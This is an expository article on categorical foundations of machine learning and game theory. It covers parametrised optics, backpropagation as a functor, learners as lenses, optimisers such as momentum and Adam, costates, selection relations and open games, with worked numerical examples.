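Capucci and colleagues apply this to generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces fake images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Their diagram of a training step shows the discriminator twice, once scoring a fake image and once a real one. Reparametrising along the copying map gives both copies the same weights and adds up their gradients from the two images. Without it, the two copies could be separate networks with unrelated weights.

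In external parametrisation, a variant of Para, the parameter belongs to a separate category, and an arrow leads from it to the object [X, Y] that represents all the systems from X to Y. Ross and Wesley (2026), in *Parameterized Quantum Circuit Semantics Through Enriched Categories*, start from the same kind of arrow but compose by copying one shared parameter, because the gates of a quantum circuit often depend on the same angles. In weighted parametrisation, another variant, each parameter comes with extra data, such as an initial state and a rule for producing the next state.

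### Parametrised optics

Applying Para to a category of optics gives the parametrised optic. With parameter (P, P′), a parametrised optic from (X, X′) to (Y, Y′) consists of a residual M and two arrows:

P ⊗ X → M ⊗ Y (the forward pass)

M ⊗ Y′ → P′ ⊗ X′ (the backward pass)

As before, moving work on the residual from one pass to the other doesn't change the optic.

A plain optic has four ports, for the input, the output, incoming feedback and outgoing feedback. Para adds two more, one for the parameter and one for the feedback about it.

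In the untied two-layer example, suppose feedback of 1 arrives from the right, which gives the slope of the output. The second layer had input 7 and has weight 3, so it sends (7, 1) for its weight and bias out of its parameter port and passes 3 to the left. The first layer had input 3 and now receives feedback 3, so it sends out (9, 3) and passes 6 to the left. Each layer needs only its input, its parameter and the feedback arriving from its right.

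A reparametrisation of a parametrised optic is an optic attached to the parameter port. Its forward pass supplies the parameter, and its backward pass receives the parameter feedback. For weight tying, this optic copies the parameter in the forward pass and adds the feedback from the copies in the backward pass. A gradient-descent optimiser attaches to the same port.

The network and player columns below follow Capucci and colleagues. The controller column follows *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto, 2024), where an agent turns states of its environment into actions.

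| Port | Network layer | Player | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | values from the previous layer | what the player observes | state of the environment |
| Output | values for the next layer | move | action |
| Feedback in | slope of the error with respect to the output | payoff | the environment's response, such as a reward |
| Feedback out | slope of the error with respect to the input | payoff passed to earlier parts of the game, if any | nothing |
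| Parameter | weights and biases | strategy | policy, a rule for choosing actions |
| Parameter feedback | slope of the error with respect to weights and biases | the player's own reward | record of states, actions and rewards |

Suppose the player is a shop owner who observes a wholesale cost of 6 and follows the rule "add 4". The forward pass applies the rule and outputs a price of 10. If the day's profit is 80, that number comes in as feedback and leaves through the parameter port as the owner's reward.

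The parameter feedback is in the same place in all three columns, but its use differs. A slope gives the direction in which to move a weight. Judging a strategy requires the reward that every alternative would bring, which selection relations use, because one can't tell from a profit of 80 alone whether "add 3" would have earned more. A controller's record is raw data, from which a learning method must still compute an update. The six ports specify only how the parts connect, so whatever is attached to the parameter port must do the evaluation or updating.

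The ports also leave open where to draw the controller. Capucci and Myers put it outside the optic, which is the plant (the process under control), and the controller's state enters through the parameter port. The heated room in the first section has this form, with the thermostat setting the heater. In Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto's version, the optic is the agent, and the parameter port holds the agent's internal model, which produces the policy and learns from the record.

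### Equality only up to reparametrisation

Para is a bicategory rather than a category. Composing three morphisms with parameters P, Q and R gives the parameter (R ⊗ Q) ⊗ P or R ⊗ (Q ⊗ P), depending on the grouping. These hold the same information but are not strictly equal, so the two composites are not equal either, as they would have to be in a category. A bicategory also has arrows between morphisms, which in Para are reparametrisations, and requires only that a reversible arrow relate the two composites.

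Researchers have recovered an ordinary category from Para by treating some morphisms as equal, and Gavranović's doctoral thesis, *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* (2024), compares the ways they have done this. One of the better-behaved ways is to treat morphisms as equal when a reversible reparametrisation joins them. For ordinary functions, allowing any reparametrisation makes far too many morphisms equal. For example, fixing p at 2 and fixing p at 3 are both reparametrisations of px, so doubling and tripling would count as the same.

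A compromise is to treat two morphisms as equal only when the reparametrisation between them reaches every value of the old parameter (roughly, when it is an epimorphism). The function r above does this, so the two affine layers would become equal to the single layer, even though they train differently. If both start with an output of 20 and take a gradient step of size 0.1 to lower it, the single layer goes from weight 6 and bias 2 to 5.7 and 1.9, and its output falls to 19. The two-layer version changes all four of its weights and biases, and its output falls to 8.1.

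Placing parametrised systems side by side raises a similar difficulty. Suppose networks A and B have two layers each. If we compose each network and then place the two side by side, the parameters come in the order A₂, A₁, B₂, B₁. If we instead place corresponding layers side by side and then compose the pairs, the order is A₂, B₂, A₁, B₁. A monoidal category requires the two results to be equal, but they match only after we swap A₁ and B₂. These swaps must also satisfy a long list of equations.

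Capucci and colleagues avoided the problem in 2021 by assuming that the order of parameters makes no difference, though they acknowledged that this is rarely true. They believed the general case would form a symmetric monoidal bicategory, where "symmetric" means that systems side by side can be swapped. Paquet and Saville sketched the structure for a symmetric monoidal category acting on itself in *Effectful Semantics in Bicategories* (2023). Gavranović's thesis sets out the monoidal structure but leaves the symmetric version as a conjecture. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto also wrote in 2024 that the symmetric version "has not yet been proven".

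Capucci and Myers have since supplied a proof. They treat Para as a double category, which separates ordinary arrows from parametrised ones and lets a reparametrisation change the input and output as well as the parameter. They show that this double category is symmetric monoidal whenever the action is, then use a theorem of Michael Shulman's to deduce that the bicategory is monoidal too. The result applies to parametrised optics because optics over a symmetric monoidal category form a symmetric monoidal category, which can act on itself.

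Spivak now states the symmetric monoidal structure as a standard lemma, in a setting where every reparametrisation is reversible. This restriction simplifies the theory but excludes weight tying as a reparametrisation, because copying one parameter into two never produces a pair of different values and so has no inverse.

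## Backpropagation as a functor

In the two-layer example above, slopes travelled backwards through the network. The first categorical account of backpropagation, *Backprop as Functor* (Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras, 2017), used targets instead. For two trainable components to learn as a unit, the later one must pass back a target for the value at the point where they meet.

### Learners and their requests

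In supervised learning, a component trains on examples that each pair an input with a target, which is the output the component should give. Suppose one component maps X to Y and a second maps Y to Z. A training example for their composite pairs an input x in X with a target z in Z. The second component can train on this example by taking the first one's output as its input and z as its target. The first component has x as its input but no target, because the example doesn't specify the desired value in Y.

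Fong and colleagues fill the gap with an additional function, the request. A learner from X to Y consists of a set P of parameter values and three functions:

I : P × X → Y (implement)

U : P × X × Y → P (update)

r : P × X × Y → X (request)

The implement function computes an output. Given an example, the update function returns a new parameter value, and the request function returns an input that would, loosely speaking, have suited the learner better. If the learner classifies images and the target is "cat", the request is a more cat-like version of the image. The request is used only when learners are composed, where it becomes the target for the preceding learner.

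Let a second learner, from Y to Z, have parameter set Q and functions J, V and s. Given x and z, the composite first computes the middle value y = I(p, x) and the request y* = s(q, y, z). It then has

output: J(q, y)

new parameters: U(p, x, y*) and V(q, y, z)

request: r(p, x, y*)

Both updates use the old parameters. Learners form a category, which Fong and colleagues call Learn, if we treat two learners as the same whenever a one-to-one relabelling of their parameters turns one into the other. Otherwise, the result of composing three learners would depend on how we grouped them, for the same reason as in Para.

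### The theorem

This definition does not involve gradients, so a learner's update and request can follow any rule. The main theorem concerns the learners that gradient descent produces, given a fixed step size ε and an error function e(u, t) that scores an output u against a target t. The error function must be differentiable in u, and for each fixed u, its slope with respect to u must take every real value exactly once as t varies. Half the squared error meets both conditions because its slope is u − t. At u = 2, for example, a slope of 3 corresponds only to the target −1.

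Under these conditions there is a functor from differentiable parametrised functions to Learn. Let E be the total error, which adds up e over all the outputs. The functor keeps the function itself as the implement function and sets

U(p, x, y) = p − ε × (slope of E with respect to p)

The request is the value t for which e(x, t) and E have the same derivative with respect to x. If the input is a list of numbers, this condition applies to each number separately. When e is half the squared error, the request is x minus the derivative of E with respect to x.

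Functoriality means that composing two parametrised functions and then applying gradient descent gives the same learner as applying gradient descent to each function and then composing the results. Both procedures give the same outputs, new parameters and requests for all parameter values, inputs and targets. The functor also preserves the placing of functions side by side, so the agreement holds however we divide a network, including within a layer. The equality is exact, but it applies to one step on one example and does not guarantee that repeated steps converge.

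### A two-layer example

The first layer multiplies its input by p and the second by q, so the network computes q·p·a for an input a. Let a = 1, p = 2 and q = 3, with a target of 5, a loss of half the squared error and a step size of 0.1. The first layer outputs 2 and the second outputs 6, which is 1 above the target.

Differentiating the whole network gives a slope of (6 − 5) × 3 × 1 = 3 for p and (6 − 5) × 2 × 1 = 2 for q. The new weights are 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 and 3 − 0.2 = 2.8.

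The layers can also be treated as separate learners. The second has input 2, weight 3 and target 5. Its slope is 2 as before, so its weight becomes 2.8. Its request is 2 − 3 × (6 − 5) = −1, which becomes the first layer's target. The first layer has input 1 and its output was 2, which is 3 too high, so its slope is 3 × 1 = 3 and its weight becomes 1.7. With the new weights, the network outputs 1.7 × 2.8 = 4.76, much closer to 5.

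The first layer obtained the right slope without using q or the target 5, because the request of −1 contained all the information about the rest of the network that the calculation required.

Fong and colleagues interpret a request as a corrected input that would reduce the error. In this example, however, the requested input of −1 makes the second layer output −3, which is further from the target of 5 than the old output of 6. The ideal input is 5/3. For this layer, the request improves on the old input only when q² is between 0 and 2. The request is on the correct side of the old input, 2, but its distance from 2 encodes the slope that the first layer has to reproduce.

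This also explains the condition on the error function, since a learner could not pass on a slope that had no corresponding target. The absolute error |u − t| fails because its slope is always 1 or −1, so no target could correspond to a slope of 3. Cross entropy, a common error function for classifiers, also falls outside the theorem because its slope is undefined at outputs of 0 and 1. Fong and colleagues point out that it does work for outputs strictly between 0 and 1, which is where outputs stay in practice.

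### Learners as lenses

The update and request functions have the same inputs, so they combine into one function from P × X × Y to P × X. This function and the implement function form a lens whose get takes (p, x) to an output and whose put takes (p, x) and a target to a new pair. A learner is therefore a parametrised lens in which each port carries the same kind of value in both directions. Brendan Fong and Michael Johnson studied the connection in *Lenses and Learners* (2019), which Fong and colleagues cite for an embedding of Learn into a category of symmetric lenses. Symmetric lenses link two bodies of data when neither determines the other. Fong and colleagues also note that learners embed into open games.

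With squared error, these lenses obey GetPut, the first of the three lens laws. If the target equals the output, the slopes are zero, so the weight stays the same and the request equals the input. The lenses generally break PutGet, which requires the new weight, applied to the requested input, to give exactly the target. In the example, the second layer's new weight and request give 2.8 × (−1) = −2.8, but the target is 5. Fong and colleagues suggested that laws of this kind might help characterise learners that learn well.

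### A flaw in the equivalence

The category of parametrised functions in the 2017 theorem treats two functions as the same if a differentiable relabelling of the parameters relates them, but gradient descent can update them differently. For example, we can write the weight of a one-weight network as p or as 2s. With input 1, target 5 and p = 2, the slope of the error is −3, so a step of size 0.1 changes p to 2.3. The corresponding value of s is 1, where the slope with respect to s is −6, so the same step size changes s to 1.6 and the weight to 3.2. Since both versions are the same arrow in the category, the functor has to send a single arrow to two learners that behave differently.

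In *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (2021), Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues identify this as a small error in the theorem. They keep the two versions distinct and relate them by a reparametrisation, which must itself be a lens. Its forward pass turns s into 2s, and its backward pass doubles the feedback.

The same effect arises in practice. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses LoRA, a method that freezes a trained network's weights and learns a correction to them as the product of two small matrices. Doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves the product unchanged but alters how it trains. If both matrices have full rank and the same step size is used throughout, two pairs with the same product train identically under plain gradient descent only when a rotation or reflection relates them.

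### The reverse derivative as a functor

Fong and colleagues also mention the error function e(u, t) = ut, which they call "rather strange". Its slope with respect to u is t, so no inversion is needed and the request is a slope. For the function that squares its input, the request is 2x · y′, which is the backward pass of the squaring lens. Cruttwell and colleagues start from lenses of this kind and drop the invertibility condition, which they say their predecessors had not justified and which machine learning does not impose in practice.

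The reverse derivative of a function f from X to Y is a function

R[f] : X × Y′ → X′

The reverse derivative of a map f : X → Y is a map R[f] : X × Y′ → X′, where X′ and Y′ are copies of X and Y that hold changes. It takes an input and a desired change in the output, and returns a change in the input. For a smooth function on lists of numbers, it multiplies the desired change by the transpose of the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives) at that input. For example, if f(p, x) = px, then R[f](p, x, y′) = (x · y′, p · y′).

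The forward derivative turns a change in the input into a change in the output. The 784-pixel network in the previous section has 101,770 parameters. If its error is a single number, one evaluation of the reverse derivative gives the slope of the error with respect to every parameter, while one evaluation of the forward derivative gives the effect of changing the parameters in only one direction.

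A Cartesian reverse differential category is a category with pairing, addition and an operation R that obeys seven axioms. Biggin and Lemay (2025), in *Reverse Faà di Bruno's Formula for Cartesian Reverse Differential Categories*, set them out in a notation close to ordinary calculus. The first four describe how R treats sums of functions, sums of feedback, identities and projections, and pairs. The fifth is the reverse chain rule. If f goes from X to Y and g from Y to Z, then

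R[f then g](x, z′) = R[f](x, R[g](f(x), z′))

The last two axioms concern repeated differentiation.

The right-hand side of the chain rule is the formula for the put map of a composite lens, with R[f] and R[g] as the two backward passes. Sending f to the lens (f, R[f]) therefore respects composition and defines a functor from the category to its category of lenses. Applying Para to both sides gives a functor from parametrised functions to parametrised lenses. We can therefore define the backward pass of each layer separately and compose the layers to get the correct backward pass for the whole network.

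Capucci and colleagues restate this functor for optics, but lenses suffice here because numbers can be copied. The survey *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (2024) describes lenses as less general than an extension of optics but powerful enough for most supervised learning.

*Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of the paper, proves something close to a converse. The result applies to any functor that gives every map a backward pass, leaves the map itself unchanged, and respects pairing and addition. The backward passes must also be additive, so that the sum of two pieces of feedback gives the sum of their results. Any such functor supplies an operation R that satisfies the first five axioms, which are the only ones a single step of supervised learning needs.

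The axioms do not require real numbers, so other categories can satisfy them, including one whose arrows are Boolean circuits. But the standard category of smooth functions excludes some of the most common parts of networks used in practice. For example, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, is not smooth because it has a corner at 0. Cruttwell and colleagues handle ReLU by using a separate theorem to add a function that tests whether a number is positive. The reverse derivative of ReLU then passes feedback on if the input was positive and returns 0 otherwise.

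### Loss, step size and optimiser as separate parts

The 2017 functor includes the error function and gradient descent, so changing either one changes the functor. In the later account, the functor only differentiates. A network's lens then takes a desired change in the network's output and returns a change for its weights. Training therefore also needs one part that turns a target into a desired output change and another that uses the weight change to produce new weights.

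A loss lens on the right compares the output with the target. Beyond it, a lens into the trivial interface supplies the learning rate by always returning −ε. On the parameter port sits the optimiser, which for gradient descent is a lens with

forward pass: p ↦ p

backward pass: (p, p′) ↦ p + p′

It supplies the current weight, then adds the change that comes back. The minus sign in the learning rate makes this gradient descent. In the example, the two accounts give the same new weights but pass different numbers between the layers.

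| | Learners (2017) | Lenses (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Into the second layer from the right | target 5 | −0.1 |
| From the second layer to the first | request −1 | −0.3 |
| Out of the first layer on the left | request −5 | −0.6 |
| New weights, p and q | 1.7 and 2.8 | 1.7 and 2.8 |

Training does not use the −0.6 that comes out on the left. If we instead hold the weights fixed and attach the optimiser to the input port, the system adjusts the input. With a learning rate of 0.01, the input goes from 1 to 0.94 and the output from 6 to 5.64. This technique is called deep dreaming. Given a picture of a landscape and the target "cat", it gradually makes the picture more cat-like. Fong and colleagues had associated such images with the request function, but according to Cruttwell and colleagues, the gradient update produces them without inverting the error function.

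### Optimisers with a memory

Most practical optimisers keep a record of earlier steps. We can represent this record as a state S added to the outer side of the optimiser lens. The forward pass then maps S × P to P, and the backward pass maps the state, the weights and the incoming change to a new state and new weights.

For momentum, the state s is the previous change to the weights, and a number γ between 0 and 1 determines how much of it to repeat:

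forward pass: (s, p) ↦ p

backward pass: (s, p, p′) ↦ (s′, p + s′), where s′ = γs + p′

(Both versions of the paper by Cruttwell and colleagues have a minus sign before γs, which would make each step partly undo the previous one.) If the last step lowered p by 0.2 and γ is 0.9, the incoming change of −0.3 gives s′ = −0.18 − 0.3 = −0.48. The new weight is 1.52, compared with 1.7 under plain gradient descent.

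In these examples the optimiser's forward pass only hands over the weight, which makes little use of the lens structure. With Nesterov momentum, the forward pass instead supplies p + γs, an estimate of where the weight is heading. In the example, the network receives 1.82 in place of 2. If q is still 3, the output is 5.46, and the slope for p is 0.46 × 3 = 1.38. The incoming change is then −0.138, so s′ is −0.318 and the new weight is 1.682. The step is smaller than with ordinary momentum because the slope is calculated using the lookahead weight. Cruttwell and colleagues remark that programmers usually handle this lookahead in ad hoc ways, whereas here it follows from the rule for composing lenses.

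Adam, a widely used optimiser, stores two running averages for each weight, one of past slopes and one of their squares. Its forward pass supplies the weight unchanged. Its backward pass updates both averages, then moves the weight by the step size times the first average divided by the square root of the second. On the first step, after the standard correction for starting the averages at zero, this ratio is close to 1 or −1. With a step size of 0.1, p and q therefore both fall by about 0.1, to 1.9 and 2.9, although their slopes are 3 and 2. The state must also include a step counter, which Cruttwell and colleagues leave out, because the correction depends on the number of steps so far.

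Because Adam rescales each weight separately, it is more sensitive than gradient descent to how we describe the parameters. Li and colleagues prove that when all weights have the same settings, Adam treats two versions of LoRA alike only if they differ by a reordering and changes of sign.

Two optimisers can also run side by side as a single optimiser, because two lenses placed side by side form a lens. In a generative adversarial network, one optimiser moves the generator's weights down the slope of the total loss while another moves the discriminator's weights up it. Not every optimiser splits in this way. Cruttwell and colleagues give the example of competitive gradient descent, which updates two sets of parameters jointly.

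All this describes a single training step. To describe many, Cruttwell and colleagues use Para again but exchange the roles of data and weights. A step is now a parametrised function from P to P that takes the old weights to new ones, and its parameter is the example (a, b). Composing two steps gives a function that takes two examples and updates the weights using each in turn. In the running example, a second step of plain gradient descent with the same input and target changes the weights from 1.7 and 2.8 to about 1.77 and 2.84, and the output from 4.76 to 5.02.

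### Is this only the chain rule?

For an ordinary network of smooth functions, the functor seems only to restate the chain rule, which every machine-learning library already implements. It gives the weights 1.7 and 2.8, as any library would, and no faster. The 2017 paper partly concedes this in its sketch of the main proof, which says that the argument "amounts to observing that the chain rule is functorial". Even the requirement that the slope be invertible, which made the first theorem look substantial, turned out to be a consequence of passing targets between layers instead of slopes.

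The categorical account has more to add where the ordinary chain rule does not settle what the backward pass should be. Second derivatives are a mild case. In one variable, the second derivative of g(f(x)) is

g″(f(x)) · f′(x)² + g′(f(x)) · f″(x)

which uses first derivatives as well as second ones. Some training methods need such information, and Cruttwell and colleagues left them for later work. Biggin and Lemay have since found the general formula for repeated reverse derivatives of a composite. It surprised them by involving forward derivatives too, and it requires an extra assumption, which holds in the main examples.

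Programs that branch cause a more serious problem. A sensor program may return either a temperature or the message "no reading". Feedback about a temperature is a number, but the message cannot be adjusted slightly, so feedback about it carries no information. Lucatelli Nunes, Simm and Vákár (2026) show in *Simply Typed Reverse-Mode Automatic Differentiation with Variants* that a model that assigns a single feedback space to each type of data cannot, in general, treat "either this or that" as category theory requires. In a case like the sensor's, two copies of the feedback space would together have to form a one-dimensional space, so each copy would need dimension one half.

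One solution is to let the feedback space depend on the output, as in the dependent lenses described earlier. Lucatelli Nunes and colleagues get the same results in a simpler programming language without such dependence. They use one space large enough for the feedback from every branch, and attach to each output a map that zeroes the coordinates for branches that did not run.

Programmers sometimes deliberately use a backward pass that is not the derivative. For example, they may round a network's weights during training to prepare it for low-precision hardware. The slope of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so using the true derivative would stop the weights from changing. The straight-through estimator avoids this by rounding in the forward pass and passing the feedback back unchanged, as if rounding had slope 1. These two passes form a valid lens, but not the one that the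 reverse derivative assigns to rounding.

We also can't make an exception for rounding and keep a functor defined on functions. Rounding x and then applying sin(πx) always gives 0, and the reverse derivative of a constant function is 0. But composing the straight-through lens with the lens for the sine multiplies the feedback by π or −π. The backward pass then depends on how we wrote the function, not only on its values.

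*Programming Backpropagation with Reverse Handlers for Arrows* (Sanada, Hoshino and colleagues, 2026) therefore assigns backward passes to programs. In its language, a programmer describes a network by naming its layers, without specifying what they compute. Separate code, called a reverse handler, then gives each name a forward part and a backward part. For a fully connected layer, the forward part fetches a matrix from memory, multiplies the input by it, and saves the matrix and the input. The backward part uses the saved data and the incoming gradient to update the matrix, then sends a gradient to the previous layer. The saved data acts as the residual of an optic, and the programmer chooses what it contains. A different handler can run the same network without training it, or train it with the straight-through estimator. Because the layers start out as names, rounding followed by the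 sine remains a different program from the constant 0.

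## Where the objective enters: losses, costates and players' preferences

On the backward pass, a layer that multiplies by 3 triples the number it receives from its right, whether that number measures an error, a profit or nothing. The backward pass determines how feedback travels, but someone still has to decide what the feedback measures and how to use it.

Capucci and colleagues leave two parts out of the parametrised optic and add them separately for networks and for games. The first is a costate on the right, which turns each output into feedback. The second is attached to the parameter port. For a network, it is an optimiser that uses the feedback to change the weights, and for a game, it is a preference that determines which strategies a player would accept.

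### A costate is a function

A costate of (X, X′) is an optic into the empty interface (I, I). By the definition of an optic, it consists of a residual M and two arrows:

X → M ⊗ I

M ⊗ I → X′

Placing the empty interface beside M adds nothing, so these amount to arrows X → M and M → X′. We can move all the work of the forward arrow into the backward pass, as we did with the doubling in the squaring lens. Only the composite arrow from X to X′ then matters:

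∫ᴹ C(X, M) × C(M, X′) ≅ C(X, X′)

For sets and functions, a costate is therefore a function from X to X′. It represents an environment that always returns the same feedback for the same output. A state is an optic in the other direction, from (I, I) to (X, X′). If the category allows discarding, a state is a point of X, because nothing to the left uses the feedback.

The CyberCat Institute's *Colimits of Selection Functions* (2024) describes costates for dependent lenses, where a costate assigns to each output one of the responses permitted for that output. For the ticket machine described earlier, a costate is in effect a customer with a fixed response to each display.

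With a target of 5, half the squared error gives the costate u ↦ u − 5, which maps an output of 6 to a slope of 1. We can build this costate from a lens that computes the loss and multiplies its feedback by u − 5, followed by a costate that always returns 1. Capucci and colleagues identify this constant 1 with the initial factor in backpropagation, which people usually omit.

A payoff table is also a costate, since it turns the players' moves into a payoff for each player. A value function is one too, since it turns a situation into an estimate of long-run reward.

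Any costate of the right type fits the network. For example, u ↦ 5 − u fits the same network, but with the same optimiser it trains the network away from the target. Fong and colleagues make a related point about their category of learners. Gradient descent gives some reason to expect each update to reduce an error, but that structure belongs to the functor that produces the learners, not to the category itself. A learner's parts can therefore use different notions of error.

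### Gradient descent, and two networks with opposite aims

For a single number p, Capucci and colleagues define gradient descent with step size α as the optic

forward pass: p ↦ p

backward pass: (p, p′) ↦ p − αp′

where p′ is the slope that comes out of the parameter port. A negative α gives gradient ascent. In the previous section, the step size and the minus sign were in the learning rate on the right, and the optimiser only added the change it received. For one network the two arrangements give the same weights. Keeping the sign in the optimiser is more convenient when several networks receive the same signal but have different aims.

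A generative adversarial network is the standard example. In the version Capucci and colleagues draw, the discriminator gives each image a score, which is low if the image looks real. The generator is trained to lower the scores of its fakes, and the discriminator to raise them.

We can follow one training step if each "image" is a single number. The generator multiplies an input z by its weight a, and the discriminator multiplies an image by its weight w. Let z = 1, a = 2 and w = −0.5, and let the real image be 3. The fake image is then 2, and the discriminator outputs −1 for the fake and −1.5 for the real image.

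The discriminator should give fakes high scores and real images low ones, so the signal is the fake's score minus the real image's score, which is 0.5. The costate returns 1 for the fake and −1 for the real image. The discriminator's two copies send back slopes of 2 and −3 for w, and weight tying adds these to give −1. The copy that scored the fake also passes −0.5 to the generator, and this is the slope for a because z is 1.

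With a step size of 0.1, descent changes a to 2.05, which brings the fake closer to 3. Ascent changes w to −0.6, which widens the difference in cost between the two original images from 0.5 to 0.6. If we swapped the optimisers, every wire and backward pass would stay the same, but a would become 1.95 and w −0.4, so the fake would look less real and the discriminator would be worse at detecting it.

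In this example, w can keep falling forever as long as the fakes stay below 3. The Wasserstein GAN limits how steep the discriminator can be. Capucci and colleagues follow this variant but leave the limit out of their diagram for simplicity.

### Selection relations

Game theory usually assumes that players find the best choice directly rather than step by step. This requires knowing the payoff of every alternative. Suppose a shop owner can charge 9, 10 or 11 and, given the other shop's price, would earn 90, 80 or 60 respectively.

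Let X be the set of choices and R the set of outcomes. A context is a function k from X to R that gives the outcome each choice would bring. A selection relation is a set ε of pairs (x, k), where (x, k) belongs to ε if the agent is content with x in the context k. For an agent who maximises a number, the relation is argmax:

(x, k) ∈ argmax if k(x) ≥ k(x′) for every x′ in X

A maximising shop owner accepts only the price of 9. An owner content with any profit of at least 75 accepts 9 or 10, and an owner who charges 11 out of habit accepts 11 whatever the profits. All three attitudes are selection relations. The definition also allows an agent to accept nothing, as a maximiser must if every choice has a better alternative. The older selection function picks exactly one choice in every context. It has neater mathematics but cannot describe an agent who is indifferent between two choices.

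In the language of lenses, x is a state of (X, R) and k is a costate. A selection relation is therefore a relation between states and costates, which lets Capucci and colleagues define it in any monoidal category and carry a preference along an optic f. The new relation holds for "x then f" in the context k if the old one holds for x in the context "f then k".

For two agents, with relations ε on X and δ on Y, a context k gives the outcomes of each pair of choices. If we fix the second agent's choice y, we get a context k_y for the first agent alone. Fixing the first agent's choice x similarly gives k_x for the second. The Nash product is

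ε ⊠ δ = {((x, y), k) : (x, k_y) ∈ ε and (y, k_x) ∈ δ}

A pair of choices is accepted when each agent is content with their own choice given the other's. When both relations are argmax, the accepted pairs are the Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises. The formula also covers other kinds of agent, such as a maximiser facing someone who acts out of habit.

In categories with randomness, two players could base their choices on the same coin toss and always match. Capucci and colleagues exclude such joint choices from the Nash product, because the product is meant for players who choose without communicating.

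### The Prisoner's Dilemma with two agents and with one

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate (C) or defect (D). Typical payoffs are as follows, with the first player's listed first.

| | Second plays C | Second plays D |
|---|---|---|
| First plays C | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First plays D | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Capucci and colleagues build the game from two copies of the player component described earlier, which they call a decision. The players observe nothing, so a strategy is just a move. They place the two decisions side by side and close them on the right with the payoff table, which leaves only the parameter ports open. The result is a costate on those ports, which is again the payoff table.

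Two players who each maximise their own payoff correspond to the Nash product of two argmax relations. At (C, C), either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. At (C, D) and (D, C), the cooperator could go from 0 to 1 by defecting. At (D, D), a player who switched would go from 1 to 0, so neither gains by switching. The solution set is therefore {(D, D)}.

If one agent makes both choices, we attach to the parameter ports an optic whose forward pass supplies the pair of moves and whose backward pass adds the two payoffs. The totals are 6 for (C, C), 5 when one player defects, and 2 for (D, D), so a single argmax accepts only (C, C). We could instead leave the game unchanged and carry argmax along the same optic. This gives a preference over pairs of payoffs and leads to the same solution.

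The second result depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector earned 7 instead of 5, the separate players would still defect, but the highest total would now be 7, so the single agent would make one player defect and the other cooperate. Merging two agents therefore does not always produce cooperation, but the example shows that changing the agent can alter the solution while the rules and payoffs stay the same.

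Earlier open games made it hard to model one agent making several decisions, because each decision had its own built-in maximiser. Separating the decisions from the maximisers solves this problem and makes the rewards explicit. Every game of the new kind determines an older open game, but you can't tell from the older game alone which agents are playing it.

### Turning learners into players

Lenses, learners and open games are closely related. Fong and Johnson (2019), in *Lenses and Learners*, show that a lens is a learner whose parameter set has one element. The lens's get function is the learner's implement function, and its put function is the learner's request function. With only one parameter value, the update function cannot change anything, so they describe this as "barely being a learner at all". *Learners are Almost Free Compact Closed* (2025) derives the same inclusion of lenses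 in learners by describing learners as parametrised lenses and making the parameter trivial.

*From open learners to open games* (Hedges, 2019) gives the other step, a functor from learners to open games. The parameters become strategies, the implement function becomes the rule for making moves, and the request becomes the value passed back to earlier players. In Hedges's interpretation, each parameter has its own player.

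The remaining task is to turn the learner's update into a best response, the strategy to which a player would switch. Hedges supposes that an input x arrives and that a function k gives a target for each possible output. The best response to p is then

U(p, x, k(I(p, x)))

where I is the implement function and U is the update. In the one-weight network from the first section, p is 2, the input is 3 and the output is 6. If k always gives the target 9 and the step size is 0.1, the best response to 2 is 2.9, which is the ordinary training step. Constant functions like this one recover the whole update rule, so the functor never sends two different learners to the same game.

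The formula uses k only at the output the learner produced, so changing the targets for outputs of 5 or 7 leaves the response at 2.9. But a maximiser's best response can depend on k anywhere, because any alternative might be better. The functor is therefore not full, meaning that it misses some games between the interfaces it connects. Hedges suggests that the only significant difference between elementary machine learning and elementary game theory is that a player's context contains counterfactuals instead of the single target in a training example.

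The difference also changes the meaning of "equilibrium". Suppose a component multiplies its input by p², the input is 1, the target is 4 and p starts at 0. The output is 0 and the error is 8, but the slope of the error with respect to p is (0 − 4) × 2 × 0 = 0. Gradient descent leaves p unchanged, so p = 0 is an equilibrium of the resulting game. A player who chose p to minimise the error would choose 2 or −2. An equilibrium of a game built from a learner is a point where training stops, which may be a poor solution.

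Repeated best response also usually fails to reach equilibrium in an ordinary game, as Hedges warns. But in a program modelling two competing firms, he replaced each firm's argmax with one step of gradient descent, and repeated steps quickly reached the market equilibrium. The functor inspired this experiment, but the program was not formally an example of it.

Hedges also asked whether one could describe an adversarial network by placing two networks inside a game that is not itself a network. The 2021 diagram partly does this by putting both networks in one system with opposed optimisers. However, both networks are still gradient learners, not players who compare every alternative.

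### Moving the preference inside the system

In the Prisoner's Dilemma diagram, the payoffs flow through lenses, but the selection relations are only labels on the parameter ports. Capucci and colleagues draw them as if they were states and note in a footnote that this is informal. A network's optimiser, by contrast, is an actual optic on the port.

Capucci (2023), in *Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games*, treats this as a serious flaw. In the 2021 paper, agents are systems attached to the parameter port, and by that standard "open games with agency" contain no agents. In the study of narrative, "diegetic" describes whatever exists inside the story, such as dialogue but not a voiceover. Capucci wants the players' reasoning about alternatives to be diegetic, so that it happens inside the game.

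He does this by sending back a whole payoff function instead of a single payoff. Suppose u gives the payoff of each outcome, the current strategy is ω, and the game has reached situation x. A player's component returns two functions:

to the player: ω′ ↦ u(play(ω′, x))

to the left: x′ ↦ u(play(ω, x′))

The player can use the first function to compare strategies with everything else fixed. Earlier players can use the second to see what would follow from other situations, given this player's strategy.

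At (C, C) in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first player receives the payoff function C ↦ 3, D ↦ 5. At (D, D), the function is C ↦ 0, D ↦ 1. Each player has a selection lens on the parameter port. Its forward pass supplies the current strategy, and its backward pass takes the payoff function and returns the set of strategies the player would accept. From any starting pair of moves, the two players together return {(D, D)}. In Capucci's simplest version, the players also see each other's payoffs. He acknowledges that this is undesirable and that using one fixed type of payoff for all games works against compositionality.

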